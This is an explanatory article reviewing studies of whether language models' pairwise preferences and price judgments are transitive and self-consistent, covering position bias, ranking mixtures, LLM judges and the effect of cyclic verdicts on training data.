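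| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Larger models are not reliably more consistent on moral questions. The larger and newer Gemma model did better than its predecessor on every task. But Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess of 8.6 points on the moral dilemmas, more than twice that of the older and smaller Qwen 2.5, though it had almost no excess on city populations (0.02 points).

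Some of these violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a shortfall can occur without a cycle. It also doesn't rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering*, which allows each outcome its own variance, because Chawla and colleagues tested models in which the noise has the same distribution for every option.

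Suppose A has an average utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has an average of 1 and C an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula then gives A over B 60% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 77%. Strong transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so these choices fall 15 points short, but every majority still fits the order A, B, C. The two studies can therefore both be right, because choices that are noisier for some options than others can fall well short of strong transitivity while cycles stay rare.

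### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves as if it had several rankings and drew one at random for each answer. Their statistical model allows up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores and probability of answering by coin toss. They tested it by holding out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the results.

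The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. The fit still assigned more than one ranking to most of the models on jokes and cities, but there isn't much reason to believe in the extra rankings if they don't improve predictions. The two most fragmented fits used almost all five available rankings, a range in which the method had worked less well on artificial data.

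A model with several fitted rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. When ranking American cities by size, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is actually 19th. The discrepancy looks more like patchy knowledge of Denver than a disagreement about what makes a city large.

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture idea more strictly. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers directly read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" before it produced a word, so they didn't have to estimate percentages from repeated answers.

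| Condition | Sets that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| The majority choices form one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| They do, and every choice has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best. Its preferences fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and in 6 of those it was decisive on every comparison. DeepSeek V3.2's preferences fit a single ranking in 9 sets, but it was not decisive on every comparison in any set.

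Of the 60 sets of seven options, 36 produced a complete ranking, far more than the 0.24% expected from coin tosses. The other 24 sets, or 40%, each contained at least one cycle. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the figure of under 1% in *Utility Engineering*, which is a share of triples rather than sets. Seven options contain 35 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to fail the whole set. If each failing set had just one, only 1.1% of all triples would be cyclic. The true share must be higher, because some models were much less consistent than that. Llama 4's choices averaged 11 cyclic triples per set across its twelve sets, where coin tosses would give about 9.

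A mixture of rankings can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong, which may reconcile the low score for mixtures with Chawla and colleagues' results. A mixture can't explain a confident cycle, because the three percentages would total more than 200, the most a mixture allows. The results may also differ because each of Wasson and colleagues' sets used only one order of presentation.

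### Does the way of asking create the cycles?

Many language models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. This bias can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. Suppose a model gives items 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.2, so it ranks them 3, 2, 1 from best to worst. The researcher always shows the lower-numbered item first, which adds 1 to the log odds that the model picks it. The model will then tend to pick 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, but 3 over 1.

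| Pair | Difference in score | Bonus for coming first | Log odds | Chance of the first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 against 3 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 1 against 3 | −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 45% |

The model usually picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. Averaging over both orders restores the true ranking.

Position bias can also produce a false ranking. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher orders every pair according to one fixed list, the model's choices will reproduce that list. Reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in one of Wasson and colleagues' sets, where Grok ranked physical care first in one order and second to last in the other. They had 30 pairs of matching sets that differed in option order. In 8 pairs, one set had a single ranking and the other had a cycle. In 26, the ranking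 or the particular violations of transitivity differed.

Chawla and colleagues' controls don't quite settle whether the models' preferences are transitive. Pooling both orders cancels a constant bonus for position, but their pooled data also combine four wordings, each of which might produce its own ranking. Analysing each wording and order separately avoids mixing wordings but no longer cancels the position bonus. A model with a slightly different ranking for each wording, plus a constant position bias, could fail both tests. Ruling this out would require averaging over the two orders while keeping the wording fixed.

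Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects differently, as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. They found that on pairs where the model had no firm preference, GPT-4o mostly answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "B". Averaging the answers over both orders of a pair then gives each option 50%, and this averaging made the utilities fit much better.

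However, a plain position bias would produce the same improvement, since averaging cancels it whether or not the model is indifferent. Suppose a model would choose X over Y 80% of the time without any bias, but coming first adds 4 to an option's log odds. It then picks X 99.5% of the time when X comes first and 7% when X comes second. The average is 53%, so a clear preference looks like near indifference.

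Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and different labels, and each model's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But widely spaced outcomes can keep the correlation high even if close ones swap ranks, and most cycles should occur among close outcomes.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the answer is a single letter, a temperature of $T$ divides the log odds by $T$, so a 60% preference at temperature 1 becomes 69% at temperature 0.5 and nearly 100% close to zero. This changes how strong the preferences look, but the option with more than half the probability stays the same. For a fixed prompt, temperature therefore can't create or remove a cycle in the model's majority choices. At temperature zero, which Zhou and Ackerman used, a 51% preference produces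 the same answer every time.

This argument fails for models that write out their thinking before answering, because temperature affects the thinking too. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and leave open whether it would help. Reasoning doesn't eliminate violations entirely, since OLMo 3 7B, one of the reasoning models in Chawla and colleagues' set, had the largest violations in the table above.

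Forcing a choice is harder to justify, because a model that picks at random when it has no preference will sometimes produce cycles. Chawla and colleagues included coin tosses in their statistical model because language models often decline to choose or say they are picking at random. Offering an "equally good" option and repeating questions would help distinguish cycles caused by random choices from real ones. Without these checks, there is much better evidence that language models violate strong transitivity than that they have stable cycles.

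### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts of money instead of forcing a choice between options. The models received a short description of a customer's tastes and answered on the customer's behalf, so the study tests their consistency as advisers and not any preferences of their own.

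One type of question asked for the highest price the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The other showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. Suppose the customer would pay 400 dollars for a flight listed at 300, and 450 for one listed at 380. The first costs 100 dollars less than the customer would pay and the second 70 dollars less, so the second would have to become 30 dollars cheaper.

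Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups, each covering one customer description and one kind of purchase, and looked for a set of dollar values, one per item, that would reproduce the average answers. For five of the models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The best-fitting values were typically off by 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

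Qwen's better result is probably not a sign of consistency. It had the largest error on hotels, so its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect every conflict.

Two more checks show where the conflicts arise. The first calculates a loop sum by comparing a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that go through a third offer. The second compares the direct answer with the difference between two separately stated prices.

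| Model | Direct answer conflicts with two-step total | Direct answer conflicts with separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% |

These conflicts are about amounts, and most would not change a decision. The direct answer and the two-step total clearly favoured different offers in 7 of 576 comparisons. A cycle would need both steps to favour one offer and the direct answer to favour the other, so at most about 1% of these checks can have produced a clear cycle. The direct answer and the separate prices favoured different offers in 19 of 288 comparisons, or nearly 7%. A shopping assistant might therefore recommend a different hotel depending on which type of question its developer chose.

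On four test paths, dividing a change into 8 or 16 small steps gave larger errors than dividing it into 2, for every model. Four paths are too few to establish a general rule, but biases that accumulate along a chain, as they do in even swaps, would make longer chains less accurate.

Ford and colleagues' conclusion depends on assuming that a dollar is worth the same to the customer in every comparison. They also point out that nobody has asked people the same questions, and people are inconsistent about prices too.

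### Do the utilities predict anything else?

A model that answers "A or B?" questions consistently may not follow the same preferences in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each comparison, one prompt offered an outcome with high utility for that model and the other offered one with low utility. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes preferred the work written for the high-utility outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do its best produced a win rate of 77%. The utilities seem to summarise how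 a model answers questions about outcomes, but not how hard it will work for them.

### Language models as judges

Inconsistent verdicts have a more immediate practical effect when a model judges other models' work. Chawla and colleagues cite research by Yi Xu and others showing that language-model judges have non-transitive preferences, which make a leaderboard's rankings depend on its *baseline*, the system it compares all the others against. If the judge prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, then C ranks first when A is the baseline, but A ranks first when B is the baseline.

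| Baseline | Which of the other two ranks higher? |
|---|---|
| A | C, because C beats A and B loses to A |
| B | A, because A beats B and C loses to B |
| C | B, because B beats C and A loses to C |

Each baseline reverses the judge's own direct verdict on the other two systems.

In the data that Liu and colleagues used to test their ranking method, the judges' majority verdicts contained a cycle in 35% of the sets of seven systems. This is close to the 40% for moral choices in Wasson and colleagues' study, which also had seven options per set.

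Interpreting this figure requires knowing the number of systems and the judge's error rate, because larger sets are more likely to contain a cycle even if the judge is equally reliable. If a judge with a transitive ranking makes random mistakes in 5% of comparisons, just under 5% of triples will be cyclic, but 53% of sets of seven will contain a cycle. An error rate of about 3% would be enough to explain all of the cycles in Liu and colleagues' data, so their 35% doesn't show that the judges had cyclic preferences. It is no more alarming than the roughly 3% of triples that would be cyclic at that error rate.

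Whether the judge may declare a tie also matters. Zhou and Ackerman showed each pair in both orders to a panel of three language models and allowed ties. In their main comparison, the panel reached a majority for one side in only 3,865 of 8,400 pairs. Close results were unsurprising because the two texts came from the same model and the same task. But a judge that had to pick a winner would have given weakly supported verdicts on the other 54%, and many of those could have formed cycles.

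Developers can also try to remove cycles afterwards. ELSPR, a 2025 method that Chawla and colleagues cite, filters non-transitive preferences out of the data used to train a judge. Deleting enough verdicts always leaves a consistent set, so a lower cycle rate in the filtered data does not show that the judge has improved. A useful test would Measure whether a judge trained on those data produces fewer cycles on new answers and agrees better with people.

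Deleting one verdict from a cycle of three also in effect reverses it, because the other two imply the opposite verdict, and the developer has no evidence that the deleted one was wrong. It is safer to first ask the judge about all three pairs again, in both orders, since this may show that one of its answers was random.

### When cyclic verdicts become training data

Language models now produce many of the comparisons that developers use for training. If those comparisons contain a cycle, whether the trained model can reproduce it depends on the kind of model. A reward model assigns each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle, and its scores will contradict some of the language model's comparisons.

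A model trained to answer pairwise questions can learn a cycle present in its training answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on such questions to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each of 12,746 questions about pairs of outcomes, another language model voted as six citizens with profiles drawn from American census data. Training on most of these questions raised Llama's agreement with the majority on the rest from 73% to 91%. But each question had its own six citizens, so the majorities could have formed cycles even if every simulated citizen had a transitive ranking. Nothing in the training would have prevented the model from copying those cycles.

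Developers can check a judge's preferences for cycles, but this check can miss a bias. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer of two answers is transitive, and a reward model trained on its verdicts would fit them easily.
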